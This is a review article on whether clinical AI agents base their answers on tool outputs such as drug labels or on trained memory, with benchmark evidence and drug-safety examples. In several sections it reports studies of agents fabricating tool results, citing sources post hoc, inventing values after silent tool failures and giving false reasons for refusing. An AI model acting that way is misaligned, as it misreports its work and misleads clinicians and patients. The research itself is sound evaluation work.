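# Do clinical AI agents use what their tools return? How to check, and how to improve it

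## What it means for a clinical agent's answer to rest on its tools

A clinical AI agent answers medical questions using a language model and a set of outside sources, called tools, such as drug labels, disease databases, patient records and dose calculators. The language model chooses what to look up, receives the results and writes the answer. Hospitals and developers want the answer to come from the tools because somebody maintains a drug label and can correct it, whereas what a model absorbed in training is hard to inspect or correct. But training usually gives the model some knowledge relevant to the question, so it can look something up and still answer without using the result.

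### Models, tools and the agent loop

A language model is a large neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. Much of the factual content of that writing ends up in the weights. This is the model's parametric knowledge, or memory, as distinct from the information it receives while answering. Memory has a cutoff date, which is December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It also has no references attached, so a dose recalled from memory comes without a source to check.

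A tool call gives the model access to newer or more exact information. The model writes a short structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `get_indications` and the name of a drug. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the request against a database and inserts the reply, called the tool output, into the text that the model is continuing. An agent does this in a loop, and after each output it either makes another call or writes its final answer.

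A tool's output is added as text to the same context window as the question. The model generates each word from both that text and its weights, and nothing in this process guarantees that it will use the database's figure rather than one it learned in training.

*TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent in detail. The agent, also called TxAgent, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that a group at Harvard Medical School trained further to choose drug treatments using 211 tools. Most of the tools just query public sources. One source is openFDA, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the labels of more than 67,000 marketed drugs. Open Targets links diseases to drugs and to the proteins that drugs act on, and the Monarch Initiative's Human Phenotype Ontology links diseases to their signs and symptoms. Descriptions of all 211 tools would not fit in the model's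 context window, so TxAgent also has a search tool, ToolRAG, for finding the others. At each step, the agent writes a thought in ordinary language and one or more tool calls, and the harness appends the outputs.

Its successor, ATHENA-R1, has 212 tools that draw on similar sources and a different base model, Qwen3-8B, which the developers refined by reinforcement learning. In *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026) describe a central design choice in which the model reasons and the databases hold the facts. This separation is better read as an aim than as a property of the system, because a base model already has many facts about drugs in its weights, and training it to use tools does not remove them.

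### One dose question, step by step

Cobenfy is a schizophrenia drug that combines xanomeline and trospium, so each dose is written as two amounts in milligrams. In one of the TxAgent group's worked cases, a 70-year-old patient with schizophrenia asks for its maximum recommended dose.

TxAgent first calls ToolRAG to find tools that deal with dosage and with age. It picks `get_dosage_and_storage_info` and `get_geriatric_use_info` from the candidates and calls both at once. The dosage tool returns a maximum of 100/20 mg twice daily for elderly patients, below the 125/30 mg twice daily for younger adults. The geriatric tool returns the reason, a higher risk of urinary retention in the elderly. The agent combines the two results, answers 100/20 mg twice daily, and explains why.

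That is the right dose, and the manufacturer's *Cobenfy Product fact sheet* gives the same geriatric maximum. In the *FDA Label for Cobenfy*, as a drug-code website reproduces it, the general maximum of 125/30 mg appears near the end of the main dosage section, and the section on geriatric patients comes next. A hasty reader could therefore take the wrong number from the correct document.

We can only guess what the model would have answered without the label. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshot*, the agency approved Cobenfy on September 26, 2024, about nine months after the base model's training cutoff, and the TxAgent group excluded drugs approved after 2023 from its own training data. However, the drug had been tested in patients before approval. *The New Horizon of Antipsychotics beyond the Classic Dopaminergic Hypothesis*, a 2024 review, describes a phase 2 trial in 182 inpatients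 with doses of up to 125/30 mg twice daily. The two trials behind the approval used the same top dose in patients aged 18 to 65, according to the FDA. So if the model's training data included a maximum dose for this drug, it was most plausibly 125/30 mg, and the trials gave no separate maximum for a 70-year-old.

### Supported, dependent, grounded

Write the agent's answer as

*A* = *f*(*q*, *o*, *m*)

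where *q* is the question with its details about the patient, *o* is everything the tools returned, *m* is the model's memory, and *f* is the agent at work. Two different things can be true of *A*.

The answer is **supported** if the tool outputs *o* state or imply its claims. Support depends only on the answer and *o*, not on *m*, so a pharmacist could check it by reading the answer and the log, the software's record of calls and outputs. The pharmacist has to check the whole claim. For example, the label gives "125/30 mg" as a maximum, but it does not support that dose for a patient of 70. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with citations, which systems often attach to a word or two whose meaning depends on the rest of the answer.

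The answer is **dependent** if a different tool output would have led to a different answer, that is, if

*f*(*q*, *o*′, *m*) ≠ *f*(*q*, *o*, *m*)

where *o*′ is the same output with the relevant fact changed. "Relevant" matters here, since an agent that changes its dose when someone edits the storage temperature is merely unstable. No amount of reading settles dependence, because it concerns a run that never took place.

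An answer is **grounded** if it is both supported and dependent. This definition follows Wallat and colleagues, who call a citation "faithful" if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Other authors use "faithful" for support alone, which has caused confusion.

The dose question can fall into any of four cells:

| | Dependent on the tool output | Not dependent on the tool output |
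|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The tool returns 100/20 mg as the geriatric maximum and the agent answers 100/20 mg. Had the label given 50/20 mg, the agent would have answered 50/20 mg. This answer is grounded. | The tool returns 100/20 mg and the agent answers 100/20 mg, but from memory. It would have given that dose whatever the label contained. |
| **Not supported** | The agent takes the general maximum of 125/30 mg from the returned label text and misses the geriatric limit beside it. A different general maximum would have produced a different wrong answer. | The tool returns 100/20 mg and the agent answers 125/30 mg, which it remembers from trial reports. |

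Both answers in the bottom row are wrong, and a reviewer who compares them with the log will find the mismatch. The lower left answer is wrong even though the agent used the tool, because the agent misread what the tool returned.

### When memory and tool agree

The upper right cell is the hard case. A newer model might have learned the 100/20 mg dose from the Cobenfy label in its training data, so its memory and the tool output agree. The agent calls the correct tool, receives the correct passage, writes the correct dose and cites the label. The text is the same whether the agent took the dose from the passage or already had it in memory and found a passage to match.

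Wallat and colleagues call the latter behaviour post-rationalization, and describe the resulting citation as "right for the wrong reason". In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence, though it may not have needed the document to answer.

To test whether the newer model follows the label, one would have to change the label, say to a geriatric maximum of 50/20 mg, and see whether the answer changes. Removing the label is not enough, because the model then answers 100/20 mg from memory but might still follow the label when it has one.

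A model's citations are poor evidence of which sources its answer rests on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by refining a probe from Wallat's group. A model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the model's own sentence into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for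 about 3% on a set of web-based ones.

These were general-knowledge questions put to a small model, so we can infer little about a clinical agent from the rates. The probe also tracks only where the citation goes, and the answer itself may well have come from the Ledger article. The probe does show that a model can attach a citation by matching words, so a correct citation is weak evidence that the answer depends on the cited source.

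In medicine, a model's memory and its tools seem to agree most of the time. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 72.2% without tools on TreatmentPC, a benchmark of 456 patient cases in which the right drug depends on factors such as pregnancy or other medication. Some of that score is probably luck, because the scoring maps each free-text answer onto one of four or five options. Even so, a model this strong could call a tool on every case, ignore every output, and still give several hundred correct answers that the outputs happen to support. Models released since GPT-5, which dates from 2025, can presumably answer more cases from memory.

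### Grounded and correct are different things

Those GPT-5 answers are also the simplest example of answers that are correct but ungrounded, because there was no tool output for them to rest on. A subtler kind arises when an agent uses its tools badly. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a correct final answer may hide an invalid route to it. It gives the example of an agent that reaches an acceptable diagnosis after choosing an unsuitable imaging tool or misinterpreting the outline that a tool drew on a scan.

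A grounded answer can also be wrong. Suppose the Cobenfy dosage tool returned only the main dosage section of the label and dropped the geriatric one. The agent would receive "maximum 125/30 mg twice daily", with no exception for age, and answer accordingly. That answer would be grounded, because the output supports it and it depends on the output, but the dose would be too high for the patient.

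With drug labels, such errors mostly come from missing or misdirected text. Tools that interpret images can also introduce errors themselves. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) argues that the typical bad output in medicine is relevant but wrong, and gives the example of an incorrect cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve used to screen for glaucoma. Such a number doesn't look suspect, so an agent that relies on its tools will use it in its conclusion. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in ATHENA-R1, where missing data and retrieval errors can propagate through its reasoning.

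So groundedness is worth having only when the tools are reasonably good. It is valuable because a grounded answer changes when someone corrects or updates the source, unlike an answer from memory.

### Why one answer seldom settles dependence

Occasionally a single answer is enough to show that an agent used its tool. If an agent reports that a patient's potassium this morning was 5.9, and the record tool returned 5.9, the number can hardly have come from training. Given the dates, the Cobenfy case is nearly as strong, but the model could have reached the answer another way. Cobenfy capsules come in strengths of 50/20, 100/20 and 125/30 mg, so a model that knew the trial dose and reasoned that older patients usually need less could have chosen the next capsule down, 100/20 mg.

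For most questions, someone has to run the agent again with the tool's output changed, and a single pair of runs is hard to interpret. Language models generally choose words with some randomness, so the answer might have changed even if the output had not. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have relied on its memory instead of the tool, or another tool may have returned the original fact, which would be a decent reason to keep the answer. Dependence can also be partial. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores how much less probable a recorded answer becomes when a tool's evidence is removed, and states that the score measures dependence, not correctness.

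Researchers therefore mostly estimate dependence as a rate over many cases. When the TxAgent group replaced its real tools with a language model imitating them, accuracy fell across whole benchmarks, but this did not show whether any particular answer had depended on the tools. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) changes a fact in the case materials or in what a tool returns, scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 by whether the recommendation changed as it should, and averages the scores.

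Such a rate needs a comparison with runs in which nobody changed anything:

effect of the tool output = P(answer changes | output altered) − P(answer changes | output left alone)

Khan and Bhuyan show how skipping the subtraction can mislead. In one version of their probe, they pasted words into passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence. They had selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the pasted words was 100%. With the pasted words it was 79 to 90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalization if the 100% were not subtracted. Sample size also matters. On one of their Wikipedia-based sets, the main version of the probe gave a rate of 14.0% from 371 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 17.8%.

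## Where in the process the tool's answer gets lost

Before a drug label can affect a recommendation, the agent has to call the right tool, the harness has to run the call, the call has to succeed, the output has to contain the relevant fact, and the model has to read that fact and use it. Because the model can often answer correctly from memory when a step fails, final accuracy doesn't show which step failed, or whether any did. Researchers have found failures at every step, though much of the evidence comes from outside medicine.

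### No call

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the tool library they had built for ATHENA-R1 and made calling the tools optional. GPT-5 called tools on 1% of the 456 TreatmentPC cases, or about five. Its accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 72.2% when it had no tools. When the researchers required a call on every case, it scored 70.2%. ATHENA-R1 called tools on every case and scored 82.9%.

Five cases cannot account for the drop to 66.9%, a loss of 5.3 points or about 24 cases, so bad tool outputs explain little of it. The tool descriptions in the prompt may have distracted the model. Chance may also have played a part, since a score on 456 cases has a margin of error of about four points either way. The 70.2% score is more informative because GPT-5 made tool calls on every case in that run and still did no better than from memory. Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lacks a learned ability to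 reason over tool outputs. That is plausible, but poorly chosen calls that returned nothing relevant would produce the same score.

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for clinical tool agents, found that agents made too few tool calls across 18 models. The benchmark has 107 tasks based on scans, pathology slides and reports. Its five tools describe an image, describe one region of it, extract text, search the web and do arithmetic. Clinicians verified a reference sequence of two to four calls for each task, and agents made fewer calls than the reference in 99.2% of runs.

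That figure probably overstates how often the models avoided calling tools. It includes runs with one or two calls, and runs that failed on errors before the agent could make more. Some of the shorter runs may also have solved the task properly, although there can't have been many, since the best model scored only 31.54 out of 100.

That model was GPT-5.4, which scored 60.74 when it answered from the images without tools. It scored only 49.50 even with the correct tool chosen for it at every step, so poor tool choice does not fully explain the lower score with tools. In one task, it had to compare the kidneys of normal mouse embryos with those of embryos lacking the gene Gpc3. It called no tool and wrote that the mutant kidneys were smaller and less branched, which is the reverse of the correct answer.

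In *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), most models skipped the tool more often than they ignored its result. The study tested 19 models on 750 single-question tasks in medicine, finance, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The prompt specified when to call a tool, and the simulated tool returned a value that contradicted what a model was likely to remember. The models failed to make a valid call on 12 to 29% of the tasks, while 17 of them made the call and then ignored the result on only 0.7 to 5.5%. Only Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which TxAgent is built, ignored results more often (30.4%) than it skipped the tool (20.6%).

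Soni left two other small models out of the main comparison because they never made a clean tool call. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible-looking values.

### A call that never runs

Such answers sometimes result from the harness rather than the model's reluctance. Some harnesses exchange tool calls with the model as plain text, so they have to stop the model after each call and run the call before the model continues writing.

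Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied a harness that didn't stop the model after it wrote a tool call, so the model went on to write a final answer in the same output. The harness checked for a final answer before it checked for calls, so it ended the episode without running the call. The answer reported the result the model had predicted.

Gurram tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, retail and medical tools. The medical tools looked up patient records, checked drug interactions and booked appointments. The nine commercial models had 469 runs in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of those runs, the model had written a call and a final answer together.

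The share of runs with a fabricated tool result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These are lower bounds, because Gurram's rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. They were also measured in one harness and may not hold in another. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when Gurram switched to native function calling, in which the model issues calls through a structured interface.

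A reviewer who reads only the answers can easily miss this. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram matched words in its answers against short reference texts, but 5.6% when he checked the tool calls, their arguments and the reported values. The answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the word match.

### Calls that fail

A call can also reach the tool and come back with an error. Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited the logs of their own entry in CURE-Bench, a competition in which agents use a library of biomedical tools to answer questions about treatments (*Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*). They counted 342,515 failures caused by a missing required parameter over 2,079 questions, about 165 per question. These made up more than 99% of all failures, yet the entry answered 69.6% of the hidden test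 questions correctly.

This suggests that many of the answers came from the model's memory. The audit did not test this, but scores from the same competition make it a reasonable inference. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) tested several models on one of the competition's two test sets. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.8% and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro 71.0%. A strong model could therefore reach about 69.6% with no working tools.

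The same score could also occur with working tools, because TxAgent scored 69.3% with them. A count of failures doesn't show how many calls succeeded, since an agent stuck in a loop can repeat one bad call hundreds of times and then get the next one right. To settle this, researchers would need to split the questions by whether the agent received any usable output and compare accuracy in the two groups.

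Demirhan and colleagues also report that 154 of 155 repeated questions received a different answer letter. This is hard to reconcile with 69.6% accuracy, because an agent that is right that often should answer both copies correctly about half the time. Perhaps the copies listed their options in a different order, so the same answer could have a different letter.

Parameter errors can also come from the harness. Gurram's prompt gave the models each tool's name and description but not its parameters, so the models had to guess them. Some wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`, and others copied the placeholder `param` from the example.

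In MedCTA, 64.2% of runs had an error in the format or execution of a tool call. In one of these runs, the image was an abdominal CT scan showing a clot in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. GPT-5.4 put its own interpretation of the image in the arguments of its first call, describing a chest scan with blocked lung arteries, and the call failed. The model's final answer was pulmonary embolism, the diagnosis it had settled on before any tool returned anything.

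### Silent failures

An error message at least signals that something went wrong. In a silent failure, the tool returns a success status but no usable data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do next, using a benchmark of 1,024 items that covers eight types of failure across 16 invented internal systems, such as a bank, a warehouse and a medical results service. Each question asks for one exact value, for example the latest hemoglobin of a fictional patient. The harness forces a tool call, and every retry returns the same useless output. The model can't answer from memory either, because the systems and their records are invented.

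A second language model sorted the responses into four groups:

- An **honest report** withholds the value and says that the tool failed to supply it.
- An **unfaithful refusal** withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a lack of permission to view lab results.
- A **hedged** response gives a value with a warning.
- A **fabrication** gives a value without one. The model may have made it up, or it may have passed on the tool's garbled text as if it were the answer.

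Sethi and colleagues call unfaithful refusals and fabrications dishonest. Their main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 of the items. They set aside the other 336 because the question asked for something the tool didn't offer, so a refusal on those grounds was true. One prompt resembled the prompts in deployed products and told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A neutral prompt left that instruction out.

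| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest, deployment prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
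| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Each cell covers 86 items, so 1.2% is one response. Across all failure types, the dishonest rate was 14.1% with the deployment prompt and 10.2% with the neutral one. Almost no responses were hedged.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were also tested with some of the same prompts. All three fabricated more often with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the smaller models had higher rates overall.

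The fabrication label covers errors that would not be equally dangerous in a clinic. A doctor who reads that a patient's hemoglobin is "[REDACTED]" will look it up elsewhere, but one who reads an invented 13.2 probably won't. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the main model, and the researchers checked it on only 30 responses, where it mostly agreed with a human annotator. Still, the gap between failures the tool reported and failures it didn't is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

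Agents can be more likely to make up an answer when a tool returns part of the data than when it returns none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 non-clinical tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced faults into 2,100 runs. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the paper calls fabrication. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when it denied permission.

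The researchers then varied only what the tool returned, at the same point in the same tasks. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

In one run, an agent had to add up revenue from a table but received only half of the rows. It reported $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. The answer was grounded in what the tool returned but was still wrong, like the Cobenfy dose from a label with its geriatric section missing. A monitor that compared answers with tool outputs helped least with such cases. In a clinic, an agent given a medication list that stops after the tenth drug could miss an interaction with the eleventh.

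Truncated data produced little dishonesty in the first study but the most fabrication in the second, probably because of what remained after the cut. Sethi and colleagues cut the output off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. Kaynar and colleagues left rows that looked like a complete answer. With partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, presumably because nothing looked wrong.

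An explicit error doesn't always prevent fabrication, either. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 33% of the controlled runs with a denial, almost as often as in those with partial data (37%). DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, but it did in 25% of the runs with partial data. The near-zero rates for reported failures in the first study may therefore not hold for weaker models or longer tasks.

### Output the agent never opens

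A model can fail to read a tool's output even when that output is complete and correct. Simulator reports, logs, search results, full drug labels and patient records may be too long to paste into the context window. Many harnesses save long outputs to a file and give the model a preview or a list of sections, and the model chooses which parts to open.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can hurt performance, though in geochemistry rather than medicine. The agents ran a simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions, mostly about numbers such as a solution's acidity after a reaction. No model scored above 46.2% without the simulator. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the context. In another, it supplied a table of contents and let the agent choose which sections to read.

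With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the GPT models skipped the report, they usually read a second file that they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same result to more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

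To isolate the effect, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 right after its first successful simulation and continued the same run with either the report or the table of contents in context. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

The agents hadn't fallen back on memory, because the second file also came from the simulator. The answer options often differed only in the last digit, so careless rounding was more likely than usual to lead to a wrong answer. But the habit of skipping the report doesn't depend on those options. GPT-5.4 still left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions that had no options. A clinical agent might similarly open the dosage section of a drug label but never the section on kidney disease.

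### Output the agent reads and doesn't use

The clearest clinical evidence of this comes from TxAgent, which got 73 of the 413 questions in the CURE-Bench validation set wrong. Xie and Zhang attributed 48 of these failures (65.8%) to poor reasoning or retrieval. In the "vast majority" of those 48, they report, the agent had gathered sufficient evidence but did not base its answer on it. Most of the other failures were formatting problems, such as a final answer that the scoring software couldn't parse.

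By that count, TxAgent failed to use good evidence on at most 48 of 413 questions, or 12%. But Xie and Zhang looked only at wrong answers, so a question counted as a success if TxAgent answered correctly from its training without using the evidence.

Xie and Zhang then had TxAgent collect the evidence and Gemini 2.5 Flash write the answer. The pair scored 74.7% on the competition's second test set, against 69.3% for TxAgent alone and 63.1% for Gemini alone. They took this as a sign that TxAgent had collected good evidence but used it poorly. But Gemini also has its own medical knowledge, so some of the gain may come from combining the two models' knowledge.

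MedCTA has a case that is easier to interpret. The task gave the agent, running on Qwen3.5-9B, a bar chart and asked which methods the study had used to detect cancer cells in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that a tumour drains into. The agent used the text tool to extract the chart's labels, which included H&E, a standard tissue stain, and CK-18, a protein marker. It answered with blue dye, radioactive tracers and surgical removal, which surgeons use to find and take out the nodes. None of these was among the labels. The agent had the right text in its context but answered from general knowledge about sentinel nodes.

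In the same way, an agent may read a changed patient chart and keep its old recommendation.

Soni's low rates for ignored results, mostly under 6%, may not carry over to more complex tasks, because each of his tasks needed only one value from one short output. TxAgent had to combine several outputs, and Xie and Zhang report that its failure to use them was more pronounced on the test questions, probably because these needed more calls and a longer context.

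### How the losses multiply

Suppose a hospital tests its agent on 1,000 questions that need a tool. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to the questions that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Rate | Questions left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the right tool | 0.95 | 950 |
| The call succeeds | 0.90 | 855 |
| The output contains the needed fact | 0.90 | 770 |
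| The agent uses the fact | 0.85 | 654 |

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

So about 65% of the answers could be grounded, although no single step looks alarming. The hospital might not notice this from accuracy alone. If the agent is right on 95% of the 654 questions and answers 70% of the other 346 correctly from memory, its overall accuracy is about 86%. That is well above the 70% it would score from memory alone, so the tools appear to be working, although they work for only about two thirds of the questions.

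Recommendations often need more than one fact. A safe dose may depend on the label, the patient's kidney function and an interaction check. If each had an independent 65% chance of reaching the answer, all three would reach it only about 27% of the time. In practice, a broken harness affects every call in a run, so failures tend to cluster and the true figure would probably be higher.

Zhang and colleagues did this calculation with measured rates. When GPT-5.2 worked from the table of contents on numerical questions, its simulation produced the correct value in 62.5% of runs. The agent saw that value in 90.7% of those runs, and when it saw the value, it answered with it 82.4% of the time. All three steps therefore succeeded in about 47% of runs. Some further correct answers came from guesses and near misses. The breakdown also showed that better simulation skills would not have recovered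 the loss, because GPT-5.2 computed the correct value at least as often with the table of contents as with the full report.

### Proposed causes

The most common explanation for skipped calls is that models can answer many questions from memory, so a call seems unnecessary. GPT-5's score without tools is consistent with this, as is the finding that 17 of the 19 models in Soni's benchmark almost never called a tool on the 250 questions that needed none. Models evidently distinguish, if imperfectly, between questions that need a tool and questions that don't. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, which would require giving an agent matched questions that differ only in whether the model already knows the answer.

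Memory can't be the whole cause, because the tool's answer still got lost when Sethi and colleagues used fictional records and when Zhang and colleagues used questions that require a simulator.

Another possible cause is training that rewards only the final answer. A correct guess then gets the same reward as a correct answer that the model looked up, so training does not favor looking it up. Gao and colleagues rewarded ATHENA-R1 for gathering evidence and using valid tool arguments as well as for correct answers, and the trained model calls tools on every case. But it had already learned from 85,340 worked examples of tool use before it was trained with these rewards. The comparisons they list vary the number of reasoning steps, the length of the training examples, the execution of tools and the size of the library. None of them trains the same model on answer rewards alone, so this cause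 remains untested.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning in writing before it acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a similar pattern on non-clinical questions. Without a thinking step, the model that directed the other agents often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it.

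Prompts that demand an answer are the explanation with the most experimental support, though only for silent failures. Sethi and colleagues tested prompts from three widely used agent frameworks, and CrewAI's, which had the firmest wording about giving a final answer, had the highest dishonest rate, 24.7%. This comparison is loose because the prompts differ in many other ways and CrewAI's was run under a simpler protocol. In their controlled test, which is better evidence, telling the model to check the tool's output reduced the dishonest rate from 14.1% to between 4.5% and 6.5%, and requiring it to state first whether retrieval had failed reduced it to 0.9%. Pressure to answer doesn't explain every failure. When Kaynar and colleagues' agents received partial data, an instruction to report unavailable data and never fabricate made no difference, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't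 noticed.

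## What answers from memory do to clinical recommendations

An answer from memory can hurt a patient when drug advice has changed since the model was trained or when the patient differs from the usual case. A clinician who checks the answer may catch the mistake, but a list of tool calls can make checking seem unnecessary.

The evidence on how answers from memory affect clinical recommendations is mostly indirect, consisting of benchmark scores, constructed cases and experts' ratings of written answers. None of the studies below followed patients whose clinicians had acted on an agent's advice, so none could have linked a patient's injury to an answer from memory. Gao and colleagues used the health records of 5.4 million patients, but only to check side effects that ATHENA-R1 had predicted.

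### Drug advice that has changed

The simplest case is a new drug, such as Bizengri, which the FDA approved a year after the training cutoff of TxAgent's base model. When a user asks what Bizengri is for, TxAgent looks up the label and answers that it treats non-small cell lung cancer and pancreatic adenocarcinoma. Gao and colleagues give a similar example with the dose of Kisunla, an Alzheimer's drug from 2024. Without the label, the model would have to guess or state that it lacked the information.

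A clinician who asks about Bizengri by name at least knows that the drug exists. But if a clinician asks for treatment options in pancreatic cancer, a model answering from outdated memory will omit Bizengri, and nothing in the answer will show that a drug is missing.

On DrugPC, a benchmark of 3,168 questions about drugs approved in 2024, GPT-5 scored 76.9% without tools and ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7% with them. The training data of newer models presumably covers these drugs, but it doesn't cover drugs the FDA approved after each model's cutoff.

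Drug labels that have changed are worse in one respect, because the model's memorized answer used to be correct. Capecitabine (Xeloda) is a chemotherapy drug for colorectal, breast and other cancers. The body converts it into fluorouracil, which the enzyme DPD breaks down. Some people carry variants of the DPYD gene that leave them without working DPD, and a standard dose can kill them.

The earlier label advised against the drug in patients known to have such variants. But it left testing to clinicians, who could "consider testing", according to OncoDaily, and it had no boxed warning on the subject. The FDA added one on October 3, 2025, as Shears reports in *U-M research and outreach inform FDA action aimed at protecting cancer patients*. Under this warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, clinicians should now test for the variants before starting the drug unless treatment can't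 wait. The FDA made the same change for fluorouracil.

Suppose an oncologist asks an agent whether a patient due to start capecitabine next week needs a genetic test. The test was optional under the drug's old label, but the patient should have it under the new one.

Before October 2025, an agent that followed the label and an agent that ignored it would have given the same answer. The second agent became dangerous on the day the label changed, even though its software stayed the same. Retraining may not fully solve this, because the training data for a 2026 model probably contains years of text with the old advice and only months of text with the new.

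A model can also repeat from memory a warning that the FDA has withdrawn. In February 2026, the FDA approved new labels for six menopausal hormone products, removing statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from their boxed warnings. A model that learned the old labels might still cite those risks as boxed warnings and steer a woman away from treatment. The agency kept the warning about endometrial cancer for systemic estrogen, according to Axios' *FDA scraps "black box" warning from menopause hormone therapy* (2025), so a model that remembers only that the FDA dropped the warnings would also be wrong.

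Some changes are too recent for almost any model to have learned. On November 9, 2026, the FDA (2026) required new safety labeling for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, because they may raise the risk of NAION, a rare but serious eye condition. An agent can learn of this change only from a tool that reads current labels, since a stored copy goes out of date just as the model's memory does.

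### Rules without their conditions

Current advice can still be wrong for a particular patient. Many drug-safety rules apply only above a certain age, below a certain level of kidney function or alongside another disease. An answer from memory that includes the warning but omits these limits will be correct only for the typical patient.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They collected rules from sources such as the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that can be unsuitable for older adults. For each rule, they recorded the drug, the patients it covers, the recommended action and any exceptions, and checked every field against the source. They used scripts to turn the rules into multiple-choice questions, and experts reviewed every question.

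Of the 467 questions, 284 describe a fixed patient. The researchers made the other 183 by changing a fact that determines whether a rule applies, such as the patient's age or kidney function. The benchmark has 89 linked pairs, in which both questions offer the same drugs and describe nearly the same patient, but the changed fact gives them different correct answers. The models received the two questions separately and had to choose every correct option and no others.

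One rule is that older adults need a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, if their creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is below 30 mL/min. In one question, a 73-year-old man has a clearance of 52 mL/min, and the model has to choose which of four painkillers needs a dose reduction. The correct answer is "None of the above". Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the clearance of 52 and identified the correct option, but then cited the general risk of tramadol building up in patients with weak kidneys and chose tramadol.

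Mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed-patient questions and 45.1% on the changed-fact questions, and every model did worse on the second set. The two sets contain different questions, though, so some of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty. The pairs are more informative, because a model that always gives the same warning gets at most one question in each pair right. On average, the models got both questions right in 20.0% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 43 of the 89 pairs (48.3%).

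| Model | Fixed patient | Changed fact | Rule applies | Rule doesn't apply | Both questions in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
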